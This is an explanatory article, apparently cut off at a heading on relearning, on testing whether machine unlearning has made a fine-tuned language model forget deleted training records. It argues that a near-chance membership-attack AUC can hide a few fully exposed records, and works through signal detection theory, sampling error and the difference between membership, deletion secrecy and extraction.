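# Near-chance attack scores as evidence that a model has forgotten training data

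## Forgetting claims and how membership attacks test them

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain records. Companies use it when a customer withdraws consent or invokes a legal right to erasure, or when private or copyrighted material is found in a training set. They then have to show that it worked. The usual evidence is a failed membership attack, in which a tester tries to distinguish the deleted records from records the model never trained on. If the tester does no better than chance, they conclude that the model has forgotten the deleted records.

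Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model by taking a base model, which another firm trained on general text, and continuing the training on its own customers' support messages. Some customers then ask the company to delete 1,000 messages. The company erases the files and runs an unlearning method on the model. It then tests whether a membership attack on the new model can distinguish the deleted messages from 1,000 messages that were never used in training, and reports an attack AUC of 0.50, the value that guessing would give. Based on this score, it tells the customers that the model no longer retains their messages.

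### Why erasing the file is not enough

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions better fit the training records. The finished model runs on the parameters alone, so erasing the 1,000 files prevents the company from training on them again but doesn't change the model it already has. Gulati and Wunder (2026) make this point about the same kind of fine-tuned model in *Deletion You Can Check*. An engineer also can't simply find and clear the parameters that hold one message because, as Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*, information from a training record may be spread across the model.

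The 1,000 messages form the *forget set*, the training records that the company claims to have removed. The other fine-tuning messages form the *retain set*. Messages that were never used in training are *held-out records*.

The sure way to remove the forget set's influence is *exact retraining*, which means returning to the same starting point (for the company, the base model) and training again on the retain set alone. Gulati and Wunder keep the same base model, optimiser, number of passes over the data and random seed, and leave out only the forget set. The resulting model cannot have learned those records through fine-tuning, but it may still contain information about them if the base model's original training text included them, which the company usually cannot check.

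Cost is the main reason to avoid retraining. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4, and deletion requests keep arriving. Fine-tuning costs far less. Gulati and Wunder's retraining runs, on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, took 150 optimiser steps each, and they remark that a developer who can afford retraining can deploy the retrained model. A third option is to split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each, and combine their predictions. A deletion then requires retraining only the model whose part contained the deleted data. But each model learns from less data, and 1,000 deletions scattered over all the parts can make retraining cost about as much as training one model on everything.

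Most unlearning methods instead start from the trained model and apply a short update that takes little compute and is meant to bring it close to the retrained model. A simple version alternates between raising the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts a record, on the forget set and lowering the loss on the retain set. The second step repairs damage caused by the first. Such methods rarely have a usable mathematical guarantee, so their developers have to measure how close the result is to the retrained model.

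### The membership game

A *membership inference attack* is a procedure that guesses, from a model's behaviour, whether a given record was in its training data. Hayes and colleagues set out the version for unlearning as a game between a challenger, who holds the model, and an attacker:

1. The challenger trains a model, picks a forget set from the training data and applies the unlearning method.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. Heads, and the challenger draws a record from the forget set; tails, a held-out record from the same source of data.
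3. The attacker receives the record and the unlearned model, but not the result of the coin flip.
4. The attacker guesses which kind of record it is, and wins if the guess is right.

The attacker may know the training procedure, the unlearning method and the kind of data involved, and may train practice models before guessing. Blind guessing is right half the time. If unlearning produced exactly the same distribution of models as retraining without the forget set, a forget-set record would look like any other record the model had never trained on, and even the best attacker could do no better than guess. The company wants to conclude from an attacker's failure that the model has forgotten. That inference requires a strong attacker, and Hayes and colleagues argue that most attacks in the unlearning literature are too weak to support it.

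### Scoring an attack on ten records

An attack usually gives each record an *attack score*, where a higher score means the record is more likely to be a training record. The tester then sets a threshold and flags every record that scores at or above it. Training lowers a model's loss on the records it trains on, so the simplest attack score is the negative of the loss. Gulati and Wunder divide a record's loss under the tested model by its loss under the base model, because some texts are easy for any model to predict.

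The table below lists ten invented records in order of score, five from a forget set and five held out. The last three columns show what happens if the tester sets the threshold at each row's score.

| Record | Origin | Attack score | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forget set | 0.97 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | held-out | 0.81 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | forget set | 0.74 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
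| 4 | held-out | 0.66 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | held-out | 0.58 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 6 | forget set | 0.52 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 7 | forget set | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 8 | held-out | 0.39 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 9 | held-out | 0.30 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 10 | forget set | 0.22 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of forget-set records that the attack flags, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of held-out records that it wrongly flags. At a threshold of 0.74 the attack flags records 1, 2 and 3. Two of the five forget-set records are among them, so the TPR is 0.4; one of the five held-out records is too, so the FPR is 0.2. *Balanced accuracy* averages the attack's success on the two groups:

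balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

Balanced accuracy here is (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6. When the groups are equal in size, it equals the share of correct guesses, in this case six out of ten.

Each threshold gives one TPR and one FPR. Lowering the threshold from the top of the table to the bottom traces the *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic"), which plots TPR against FPR. The curve starts at zero on both axes, then moves up by 0.2 for each forget-set record and right by 0.2 for each held-out record. The *AUC* is the area under this curve. Each held-out record adds a strip 0.2 wide and as tall as the TPR at that point, so the AUC is 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 0.52.

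The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen forget-set record scores above a randomly chosen held-out one, with ties counting half. The table has 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. Record 1 scores above all five held-out records, record 3 above four, records 6 and 7 above two each, and record 10 above none. That makes 13 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is again 0.52. The company's test has a million pairs, and an AUC of 0.50 means the forget-set message had the higher score in about half of them.

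An AUC far below 0.5 is not evidence of forgetting either. If held-out records nearly always scored higher than the forget set, an attacker could reverse every guess and turn an AUC of 0.10 into 0.90. Gulati and Wunder therefore accept only AUCs near chance, from 0.45 to 0.55, a range they set by engineering judgement rather than a statistical test.

### From privacy attack to test of forgetting

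Membership attacks began as a way to measure how much a model reveals about the people in its training data. Shokri and colleagues built the first ones against machine-learning classifiers in 2017. Their attacker trains several *reference models* (they called them shadow models) to imitate the target. Since the attacker knows which records each reference model trained on, it can use their outputs to train a second classifier that recognizes training records from a model's outputs.

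Researchers later used membership attacks to test unlearning. Developers often compare an unlearned model with a retrained one by accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and unseen test data, as *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes. But two models can be equally accurate while one still treats its old training records differently, and a membership attack is meant to detect that difference. Hayes and colleagues describe several early adaptations. Some groups ran Shokri's attack directly on the unlearned model. Golatkar and colleagues trained an attacker on the entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are, and checked whether it did as well against the unlearned model as against a retrained one. *How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025), a survey, collects papers with a looser standard, which requires only that the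 attack succeed less often after unlearning than before.

A fixed target of 0.5 is simpler still, since it needs neither the original model nor a retrained one. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026), a survey, calls membership attacks a standard privacy test for unlearned models. In *SMI*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the practice of counting records as successfully forgotten when they evade detection, and reject it as fundamentally flawed.

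### How recent papers read a score near 0.5

Some papers explicitly aim for a near-chance attack score. *TraceHiding* (2025), on unlearning for mobility data, puts the attack's AUC against a successfully unlearned model at close to 50%. It treats a lower AUC as better, which is true only down to chance. In *Delete and Retain*, Goel and Sridhar (2025) want an AUC of about 0.5 on the documents they delete from a text classifier, but they also want the attack to do about as well against their model as against a fully retrained one.

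Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, report attack scores for the original and retrained models, which can be compared with a near-chance score after unlearning. They set out to make an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, forget a random 10% of its training images. Their attack had an AUC of 0.595 against the original model, 0.510 after their unlearning method and 0.502 after retraining. They read values close to 0.5 as matching the goal of unlearning, but they also report accuracy and the gap to the retrained model, and they say that no set of attacks can certify the absence of leakage. How much change a near-chance score indicates depends on the original model's score. On CIFAR-10, the original model's score is less than 0.1 above that of the retrained model, which never trained on the deleted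 images. With a different classifier and a harder image collection, Tiny-ImageNet, the same attack scored 0.878 against the original model when 1% of the images were to be deleted, so a result of 0.51 there would indicate a much larger change.

Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning*, give 0.50 as the ideal AUC and treat the attack as a supplement to their main measure, which is how closely the unlearned model's predictions match a retrained model's. They too used CIFAR-10 with a random 10% deleted, and drew up to 5,000 forget-set and 5,000 held-out images for the attack. Their method's AUC of 0.522 was close to the 0.501 for retraining, but they also report a large difference at a stricter threshold. When the attack wrongly flags only 1% of held-out images, it catches 8.2% of the forget set in their model and 1.2% in the retrained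 one. Their table needs some caution because it gives an AUC of 0.612 to SISA, a method that retrains on separate parts of the data. Done correctly, SISA leaves no trace of the deleted images and should score about the same as retraining.

Results in *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) show that a near-chance score can mean little by itself. Mandal and Gottwald made image generators forget whole classes, including the male faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They then ran a loss-based attack, with the training photographs of men as members and unused ones as non-members. After unlearning, the AUC was 0.503 (95% confidence interval 0.494 to 0.511), and they interpreted such values as minimal leakage under this attack. But the original model, which had trained on all the member photographs, scored 0.502, so the attack could not detect them even before unlearning.

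Mandal and Gottwald draw only a limited conclusion from this. They ran the attack partly to see whether unlearning makes privacy worse, and found little sign that it does. They also report the TPR at an FPR of 1%, and they tried a *relearning attack*, which trains the unlearned model briefly on a few forgotten examples and measures how fast the forgotten class returns. After 50 training steps on 20 photographs of men, the model's output of male faces had risen 1.36 times as much as that of a model trained only on the retain set. They conclude that the CelebA model still encodes the forgotten data. This result comes from a single run with 128 generated images per measurement. It can be true alongside the membership result because it concerns a class of faces, while the membership attack concerns individual photographs. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the forgotten digit returned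 more slowly in the unlearned model than in the retrained one.

The company's AUC of 0.50 is consistent with a model that has forgotten the 1,000 messages. It is equally consistent with an attack that could not have detected them in the original model, or with a model that still exposes a few messages whose scores barely affect the average. The company would have to add to its test to rule out these other explanations before the result supported what it told its customers.

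## How an average score near 0.5 hides exposed records

The AUC averages over every pairing of a forget-set record with a held-out one, so a single record has little effect on it. In the company's test, each deleted message appears in 1,000 of the million pairs. A message that looks like any held-out message would score higher in about 500 of its pairs. Scoring higher in all 1,000 instead raises the AUC by only 0.0005. Ten messages that an attacker could identify with certainty would therefore raise it from 0.500 to just 0.505.

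How much exposure a near-chance AUC can hide depends on how the scores are distributed. Signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer can tell a signal from noise, provides the mathematics for working this out. Psychologists use it to study recognition memory. Participants study a list of words, then see those words mixed with new ones and judge which are old. Studied words correspond to training records, new words to held-out records, and the strength of a participant's memory to the attack score. Participants also rate their confidence, and researchers use the ratings as thresholds to plot an ROC curve.

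Green and Swets showed in 1966 that the area under the ROC curve (AUC) equals the share of correct answers in a forced choice, where the observer sees one signal and one noise stimulus and has to pick the signal. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained the result to radiologists and noted that the proof assumes nothing about the shape of the two distributions. Very different distributions can therefore have the same AUC. Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell (2022), in *Recognition Memory*, warn that two groups of participants can get the same forced-choice score for entirely different reasons, and they generally prefer tests that measure the whole ROC curve.

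### A small shift in every score

The standard model, as described by Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, assumes that both groups of scores follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread. We can choose the scale so that held-out scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Forget-set scores then have a mean of d′ (pronounced "d prime") and a standard deviation of 1. Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An attack that flags every score above a threshold c has

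FPR = 1 − Φ(c)

TPR = 1 − Φ(c − d′)

To find the AUC, take one record from each group and subtract the held-out score from the forget-set score. The difference is also normal, with mean d′. Its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of the two scores add. The forget-set record wins the pair when the difference is positive, so

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

An AUC of 0.505 corresponds to a d′ of 0.018. To keep the FPR at 0.1%, the attacker has to set the threshold at 3.09, which gives a TPR of about 0.11%. In the company's test, the attack would flag roughly one deleted message and one held-out message, and the attacker could hardly tell which was which.

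This model assumes that unlearning leaves the same small trace on every record in the forget set, and there is little reason to expect that. If the assumption held, a near-chance AUC would be good evidence of forgetting, because d′ alone determines the ROC curve, and an AUC close to 0.5 would mean that the TPR is close to the FPR at every threshold.

### A few exposed records among many at chance

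Some models of memory allow a strong trace for some items and none for others. *Recollection and Familiarity* (Yonelinas, Aly and colleagues, 2010) describes recognition as a combination of two processes. Familiarity follows the standard model, in which every word has some and studied words have more on average. Recollection, the retrieval of details about the moment of study, has a threshold, so it helps participants recognize some words and gives no help with the others. Participants can confidently recognize the words they recollect while accepting hardly any new ones, so the ROC curve starts above zero on the TPR axis. Its starting height estimates the share of studied words recollected.

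In an experiment in *Consciousness, Control, and Confidence* (Yonelinas, 2001), students studied some words with full attention and later rated each test word on a six-point scale from "sure it was new" to "sure it was old". They gave the "sure it was old" rating to 49% of the words they had studied with full attention and to 2% of new words.

Deleted records could follow a similar pattern if the model still responds distinctively to a few of them and treats the rest like text it never saw. Suppose that a share p of the forget set is fully exposed, which means that each of these records scores above every held-out record, and that the scores of the rest follow the held-out distribution. The attack then catches all the exposed records, and it catches the others at the same rate at which it wrongly flags held-out records:

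TPR = p + (1 − p) × FPR

An exposed record always wins its pair, and any other forget-set record wins half the time:

AUC = p + (1 − p) / 2 = (1 + p) / 2

With p at 1%, the AUC is 0.505, the same as for the small shift. But at an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR is about 1.1%, ten times as high as under the small shift. In the company's test, the attack would flag 11 deleted messages and one held-out message. An attacker who assumed every flagged message had been deleted would be right about 92% of the time, compared with about 51% under the small shift.

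This idealized model predicts a straight ROC curve, but experiments on detecting faint signals produce a bowed one, which a National Academies text gives as one reason for rejecting the pure threshold model of perception. Some deleted records would probably be partly exposed, which would bend the curve. Medical researchers still find a similar pattern in patients. Parodi, Verda and colleagues (2022), in *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*, say that a lopsided curve that stays above the chance line may mean that only a subgroup of patients has raised levels of a disease marker.

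### Remembered and over-forgotten records cancel out

Exposed records raise the AUC, but it can still be exactly 0.5 when many records are exposed, if other forget-set records score below the held-out ones. An unlearning method that raises the loss on the forget set can cause this by pushing the loss on some records above what it would be if the model had never trained on them. A loss-based attack gives these over-forgotten records unusually low scores. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 deleted messages score above every held-out message, 50 score below every held-out message, and the other 900 are at chance. The AUC is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.5.

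Milder over-forgetting can also hide exposed messages. Suppose that 50 messages are fully exposed, so an attacker could identify them with certainty, and that unlearning has pushed the scores of the other 950 too low by 0.093 standard deviations. Each of those 950 messages wins about 47.4% of its pairs, and the AUC is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.474 = 0.50.

Normal distributions with unequal spread give a smoother version of the same effect. Let both groups have a mean score of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for the held-out set and 2 for the forget set. The difference between a random forget-set score and a random held-out score then has a mean of 0 and is positive half the time, so the AUC is exactly 0.5. The threshold for an FPR of 0.1% is still 3.09, but that is only 1.55 standard deviations above the forget set's mean, so 6.1% of forget-set scores exceed it. In the company's test, the attack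 would flag 61 deleted messages and one held-out message. The table compares the TPR under the three models.

| FPR | Small shift in every score (AUC 0.505) | 1% of records fully exposed (AUC 0.505) | Doubled spread (AUC 0.500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| 1% | 1.05% | 2.0% | 12.2% |
| 10% | 10.3% | 10.9% | 26.1% |
| 50% | 50.7% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 90.3% | 90.1% | 73.9% |

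When the spread is doubled, the remembered records put the ROC curve above the chance line up to an FPR of 50%, and the over-forgotten records put it below the line after that. The areas between the curve and the line are equal in the two halves, so the AUC is exactly 0.5.

It is unclear whether real scores behave like this. In recognition experiments, studied words do tend to vary more than new ones, and the ROC curves that Yonelinas describes as typical imply a spread about 1.1 to 1.7 times as wide. *Dual-process theory and signal-detection theory of recognition memory*, a 2007 review, finds that both the unequal-spread model and the two-process model describe the curves accurately. But the unequal-spread model predicts below-chance performance at some thresholds, and in their 2022 chapter Yonelinas and colleagues count this against it as a theory of memory. Similarly, *Determining Roe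 and Metz model parameters*, on simulating radiologists' ratings, points out that curves fitted to reliable data lack the "hooks" where a curve crosses the chance line, which suggests that the true curves have none.

These objections carry less weight for unlearning. It would be odd if studying a word made it seem less familiar than a new one, but an unlearning method deliberately lowers the scores of the forget set. The results of Partohaghighi and colleagues, an AUC of 0.522 with 8.2% of the forget set identified at an FPR of 1%, fit this explanation. Those 8.2% scored above 99% of the held-out images, so they contribute at least 0.081 to the AUC. Since the total is only 0.522, the other 91.8% can have outscored held-out images in no more than about 48% of pairs. As a group, then, these remaining deleted images tended to score slightly lower than images the model had never trained on, although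 sampling error could account for part of the difference.

### How sampling error widens the range

All of these figures assume that the tester knows the true AUC. A measured AUC also depends on which records happened to be in the test. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for its standard error, the typical size of this chance variation. With m forget-set records, n held-out records and a true AUC of A, it is

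SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn) )

Q₁ is the chance that two random forget-set records both score above a random held-out record, and Q₂ is the chance that one random forget-set record scores above both of two random held-out records. If both groups have the same score distribution, A is 0.5, and each of the three records has a 1/3 chance of scoring lowest and a 1/3 chance of scoring highest, so Q₁ and Q₂ are both 1/3. With 1,000 records in each group, the standard error is 0.013.

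A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the company's measured AUC of 0.500 is compatible with a true value from about 0.475 to 0.525. The true AUC would be 0.525 if 5% of the messages were fully exposed and the rest were at chance. The result is therefore compatible with about 50 fully exposed messages, even without any over-forgetting. A model that exposed that many would produce a measured AUC of 0.500 or lower about one time in forty.

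Hanley and McNeil warn that a small study that finds no significant difference may have missed a real one. Larger samples help slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many records. For a true AUC of 0.505 to lie two standard errors above chance, the company would need about 27,000 deleted messages and as many held-out ones, but it has only 1,000 deleted messages. With that number fixed, adding held-out messages cannot reduce the standard error below about 0.009. The same data would be far more informative at a strict threshold. If 50 of the deleted messages were fully exposed, an attack with an FPR of 0.1% would flag about 51 deleted messages and one held-out message.

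### When a near-chance AUC limits exposure

A near-chance AUC does put a limit on exposure if the attack is the best one possible. The best attack ranks records by their *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the attacker's evidence if the record came from the forget set, divided by its probability if the record was held out. The Neyman-Pearson lemma (1933) shows that no other rule has a higher TPR at any given FPR. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) describes this attack's ROC curve as an upper envelope, since the curves of all other attacks lie on or below it.

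The best attack's curve is also *concave*, meaning that it never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. As the threshold falls, the attack flags records in order of decreasing likelihood ratio. The curve's slope at each point equals the likelihood ratio at the threshold, so the curve never gets steeper from left to right.

The limit follows from that shape. Find the point on the curve where the TPR exceeds the FPR by the most, and draw straight lines from it to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot. The area under these two lines is (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2. A concave curve lies on or above both lines, so its AUC is at least as large as this area. Rearranging gives

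largest value of (TPR − FPR) ≤ 2 × AUC − 1

Parodi and colleagues use the same construction to show that the AUC of a concave curve is an upper bound on the best balanced accuracy. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, measure how far apart two distributions are by the best possible AUC minus 0.5. They cite an inequality which, restated in terms of TPR and FPR, means that this measure is at least half the largest gap between the two rates and at most the whole gap. So if the best attack has an AUC close to 0.5, the two groups of records are hard to tell apart overall.

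Even so, a few records can be fully exposed. If the best attack has a true AUC of 0.505, the largest gap between TPR and FPR is at most 0.01. A threshold just above the highest held-out score catches every fully exposed record without any false positives, so the gap is at least as large as the exposed share, and that share can be no more than 1%. But 1% of the company's forget set is ten messages, and 1% of a million records is 10,000. The limit can't be tighter, because the gap is exactly 0.01 when 1% of records are fully exposed and the rest are at chance. A true AUC of exactly 0.5 for the best attack would rule out exposure, but no finite sample can establish one. With 1,000 records in each group, a measured AUC of 0.500 is consistent with a gap of about 0.05, even for the best attack.

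The limit can fail completely for weaker attacks, because their curves need not be concave. In the doubled-spread example the AUC is 0.5, so the formula would allow no gap, yet a threshold of 1.36 flags 25% of the forget set and only 9% of the held-out records. The attack is weak because it flags only high scores, even though very low scores are also more common in the forget set. Landy explains that the best rule here flags both very high and very low scores. On the same scores, that rule has an AUC of 0.705 and catches 10% of the forget set at an FPR of 0.1%. An attacker could therefore also recognize many over-forgotten records as deleted, because the unlearning method pushed their scores too low.

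A tester can look for this problem in the ROC curve. Medlock and Oppenheim (2020), in *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests*, show how to turn a curve that is not concave into the best one available from the same scores, by cutting it into segments and rejoining them with the steepest first. With doubled spread, the steep segments are at the two ends, at the very high and very low scores, and putting them together gives the curve with the AUC of 0.705. With a limited number of records, some segments will be steep by chance, and sorting them will raise the AUC even if the model has forgotten everything. The tester should therefore use one set of records to choose which scores to flag and another to measure the result.

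A concave curve does not prove that the attack is the best possible either. Medlock and Oppenheim prove only that no other rule could do better with the same score, and a different score might carry more information. If an attack scored every record at random, its ROC curve would be the chance line, and no rule using only those scores could improve on it. The attack that Mandal and Gottwald ran on celebrity photographs was nearly that uninformative even before unlearning. To find the limit for all attacks on the model, the tester would need the likelihood ratio for everything an attacker could observe. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, call that calculation intractable for neural networks, and their attack approximates it using the losses of reference models.

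### The case against average scores

Carlini and colleagues argue that privacy should not be judged by averages, because an attack that reliably identifies even a few people in a sensitive dataset has succeeded. They compare two imaginary attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about each user. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but A is a serious threat to the people it identifies, while B is practically useless. They put the AUC of attack A at about 51%. The formula for fully exposed records gives (1 + 0.001) / 2, or 50.05%, which would make the exposure even harder to see in the average.

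Averages can also make a weak attack look strong. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures, half of CIFAR-10, and held out the other half. A simple loss-based attack had a balanced accuracy of 60%. But it was right about only 48% of the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, the ones it was most confident were training records. It was right about all of the 1% with the highest loss, which it classified as held-out. The attack was good at recognizing held-out pictures but almost useless for finding training records, and it did no better than chance at false-positive rates below 20%.

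Balanced accuracy misses this difference because it gives both kinds of error the same weight, though they often matter differently to an attacker. Someone using a membership attack to pick out genuine training text from a model's output can tolerate missing some of it, but every false positive makes the selection less useful. The AUC has a related problem because it averages over all false-positive rates. More than half of its value comes from the part of the curve where the attack flags over 50% of the held-out records, and no attacker could act on flags that unreliable.

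Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, together with the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which stretch out its low end. By this measure, their attack identified ten times as many training records as earlier attacks did. They prefer these rates to precision, the share of flagged records that are training records, because precision depends on how common training records are among those tested, which an attacker often does not know.

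Measuring the TPR at a low FPR requires many held-out records. The company has only 1,000, so a single wrongly flagged message makes the FPR 0.1%. It therefore cannot measure the TPR at an FPR of 0.001%.

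## Deciding what "forgotten" is to mean

The company told its customers that the model no longer retains their messages. A customer could take this to mean at least five different things, which need different tests. An attack AUC of 0.50 is direct evidence about only the first claim in the table.

| Claim | What would refute it | Access the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Membership:** the released model does not distinguish the record from held-out ones | An attack that separates forget-set records from held-out records better than chance | Outputs of the released model |
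| **Retraining:** the model behaves like one retrained without the forget set | A difference from retrained models that is larger than the differences among them | Outputs of the released model and of several retrained ones |
| **Deletion secrecy:** nobody can tell that the company deleted the record | A method that picks out deleted records from other candidates | Usually outputs of the model before and after deletion |
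| **Extraction:** nobody can get the record's content out of the model | A prompt that makes the model reproduce content it could only have learned from the record | Outputs of the released model |
| **Relearning:** the content does not return after further training | Content that returns faster or more fully than in a retrained model given the same training | Weights, or a service that fine-tunes the model, plus a retrained model |

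Gulati and Wunder distinguish three levels of access. An outsider sees only the released model's outputs. An authorized auditor can also query the model from before the deletion and measure how each record's loss changed. The highest level adds the weights and their gradients, which indicate how training on a record would change the weights. Each level includes the one below, but real testers do not always fit this order. Someone who downloads an openly released model has its weights but may never have had access to the earlier version. Access to outputs also varies. A chat window shows only text, while a programming interface may also give the probability of each token (a word or part of a word), which the tester needs to compute the loss.

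### Chance-level membership in a broken model

A membership attack compares two groups of records under one model, so an unlearning method can make the attack fail by damaging the model. Gulati and Wunder tried seven strengths of the method that alternates between raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set. At four of them, the average attack AUC was between 0.45 and 0.55, the range they treat as chance. But the models' perplexity on the retain set rose by a factor of 13 at the mildest of these four settings and 49 million at the most extreme. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain. A model that predicts all text badly can give deleted and held-out records similar scores, but it doesn't behave like a retrained model.

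The opposite can also happen. Suppose a support agent's reply quotes a deleted message in full, and the reply stays in the retain set. If the company retrained from scratch on that set, the new model would still learn the quoted text. The retraining claim would be true, but a membership attack might flag the message, and someone might be able to extract it. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that even after exact unlearning, other records can still carry information about a deleted one.

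Retraining protects even less when people decide what to delete after seeing a published model. Chourasia and Shah (2022) show in *Forget Unlearning* that such requests make the records in a database depend on one another. The remaining data, and a model trained on it, can then reveal something about a deleted record.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) gives separate names to two aims that these cases show to be different. "Untraining" removes the influence of particular records, while "unlearning" removes a behaviour, and the forget set may contain only some examples of that behaviour. A customer who wants the model to stop revealing their address is asking for unlearning, and deleting one message may not achieve it.

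### Deletion can leave its own trace

Exact retraining raises the loss on deleted records, while the loss on retained records stays low. Someone who can query the model before and after retraining can use this difference to work out which records the company deleted. Gulati and Wunder tested this on two language models and two text collections. After exact retraining, their two best detectors separated deleted from retained records with AUCs between 0.9936 and 0.9999. On one of the collections, ArxivMIA, the membership attack on the same retrained models had an average AUC of 0.47. Their attack therefore gave no evidence against the membership claim, even though the deletion-secrecy claim was clearly false for the same models.

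Finding a few deleted records in a large collection is harder. Gulati and Wunder estimate that if there were one deleted record for every 100 others, only 37% to 79% of the records their detectors flagged would have been deleted.

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) warned that deleting a record may leave it more exposed, because an attacker can compare the model's outputs from before and after the deletion. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) treats reconstructing a deleted record as a separate threat from identifying it, and demonstrates both. An attacker with the weights of both versions has more evidence, since, as *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) points out, the difference between the models reflects information about the deleted data.

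Retained records are at risk too. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, found that comparing the two versions of an image classifier helps to identify records that the company kept, because the model's predictions tend to change less for those records than for ones it never saw. They add that people who request a deletion have a good reason to query both versions, to check that it worked.

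A company can use the same kind of comparison as evidence that it acted on a request. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, call an unlearning method auditable if a provider with the model from before and after unlearning can separate the forget set from the retain set by how much each record's likelihood changed. They tested eleven methods on TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts about fictional authors, for auditability, forgetting, performance on retained data, and leakage to outsiders who see only the deployed model. No method passed all four tests. Several were auditable but leaked to outsiders, while CEU leaked little but produced no clear change that the provider could use as evidence.

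But a change in likelihood is weak evidence of deletion. On ArxivMIA, when Gulati and Wunder gave a model routine training on 200 new records and deleted nothing, the loss on the forget set still rose by 13% of the rise that exact retraining produced. A provider can also create the change deliberately. Tiwary and colleagues propose extra training that widens the gap between the forget set and the retain set. Their system then drafts answers with the original model and rejects any draft that is much more probable under that model than under the unlearned one. They report that forgetting and leakage match those of a retrained model. But the provider is still running the original model, and anyone who obtained its weights would have everything it learned from the deleted records.

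### Recognizing a record is not the same as extracting it

A successful membership attack shows that a model responds differently to a record, but the attacker may still be unable to recover the text. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested both membership inference and text recovery on the same records. They trained a language model with 140 million parameters on about 7 million web texts, using each text once. They ran a membership attack calibrated with 128 reference models and took the 1,000 texts with the highest scores. Of these, 713 were training texts.

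Next, they took the first 50 tokens of each text as a prompt and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. For the training text that was easiest to extract, the probability was about 1 in 100,000. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is then

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

which reaches 90% at about 230,000 attempts. All the other correctly identified training texts would take more. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between membership scores and ease of extraction, and suggest that the two attacks capture different signals of memorization.

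The result may not carry over to the company's model. Hayes and colleagues looked only at texts with the highest membership scores, and a correlation is harder to detect within such a narrow range. They also trained their model on each text only once, whereas fine-tuning often repeats the data (Gulati and Wunder used six passes). But the experiment shows that a membership test can detect a record that is still very hard to extract with this kind of prompt.

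Whether a model counts as having forgotten can also depend on the language and script of the prompt. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, applied an unlearning method to Llama 3 in English and then tested the same invented facts in other languages. By TOFU's criterion, the model had forgotten the facts in English, Spanish, Italian, and Hindi written in Latin letters, but not in Hindi's own script. The criterion compares the model statistically with one that never trained on the facts, and a p-value above 0.1 counts as forgetting. Failing the test means that the two models detectably differ, but it doesn't show that someone can recover a fact. Passing is also weak evidence, because a test with too few questions would find no difference either.

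Lizzo and Heck used only one unlearning method for this comparison, but someone testing only in English would have missed the failure. They recommend testing first with the original questions, then with versions that keep the same meaning, such as paraphrases and translations, and finally by trying to recover the information through extraction or relearning. They accept that even these three levels of testing cannot certify deletion.

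### Content can return after further training

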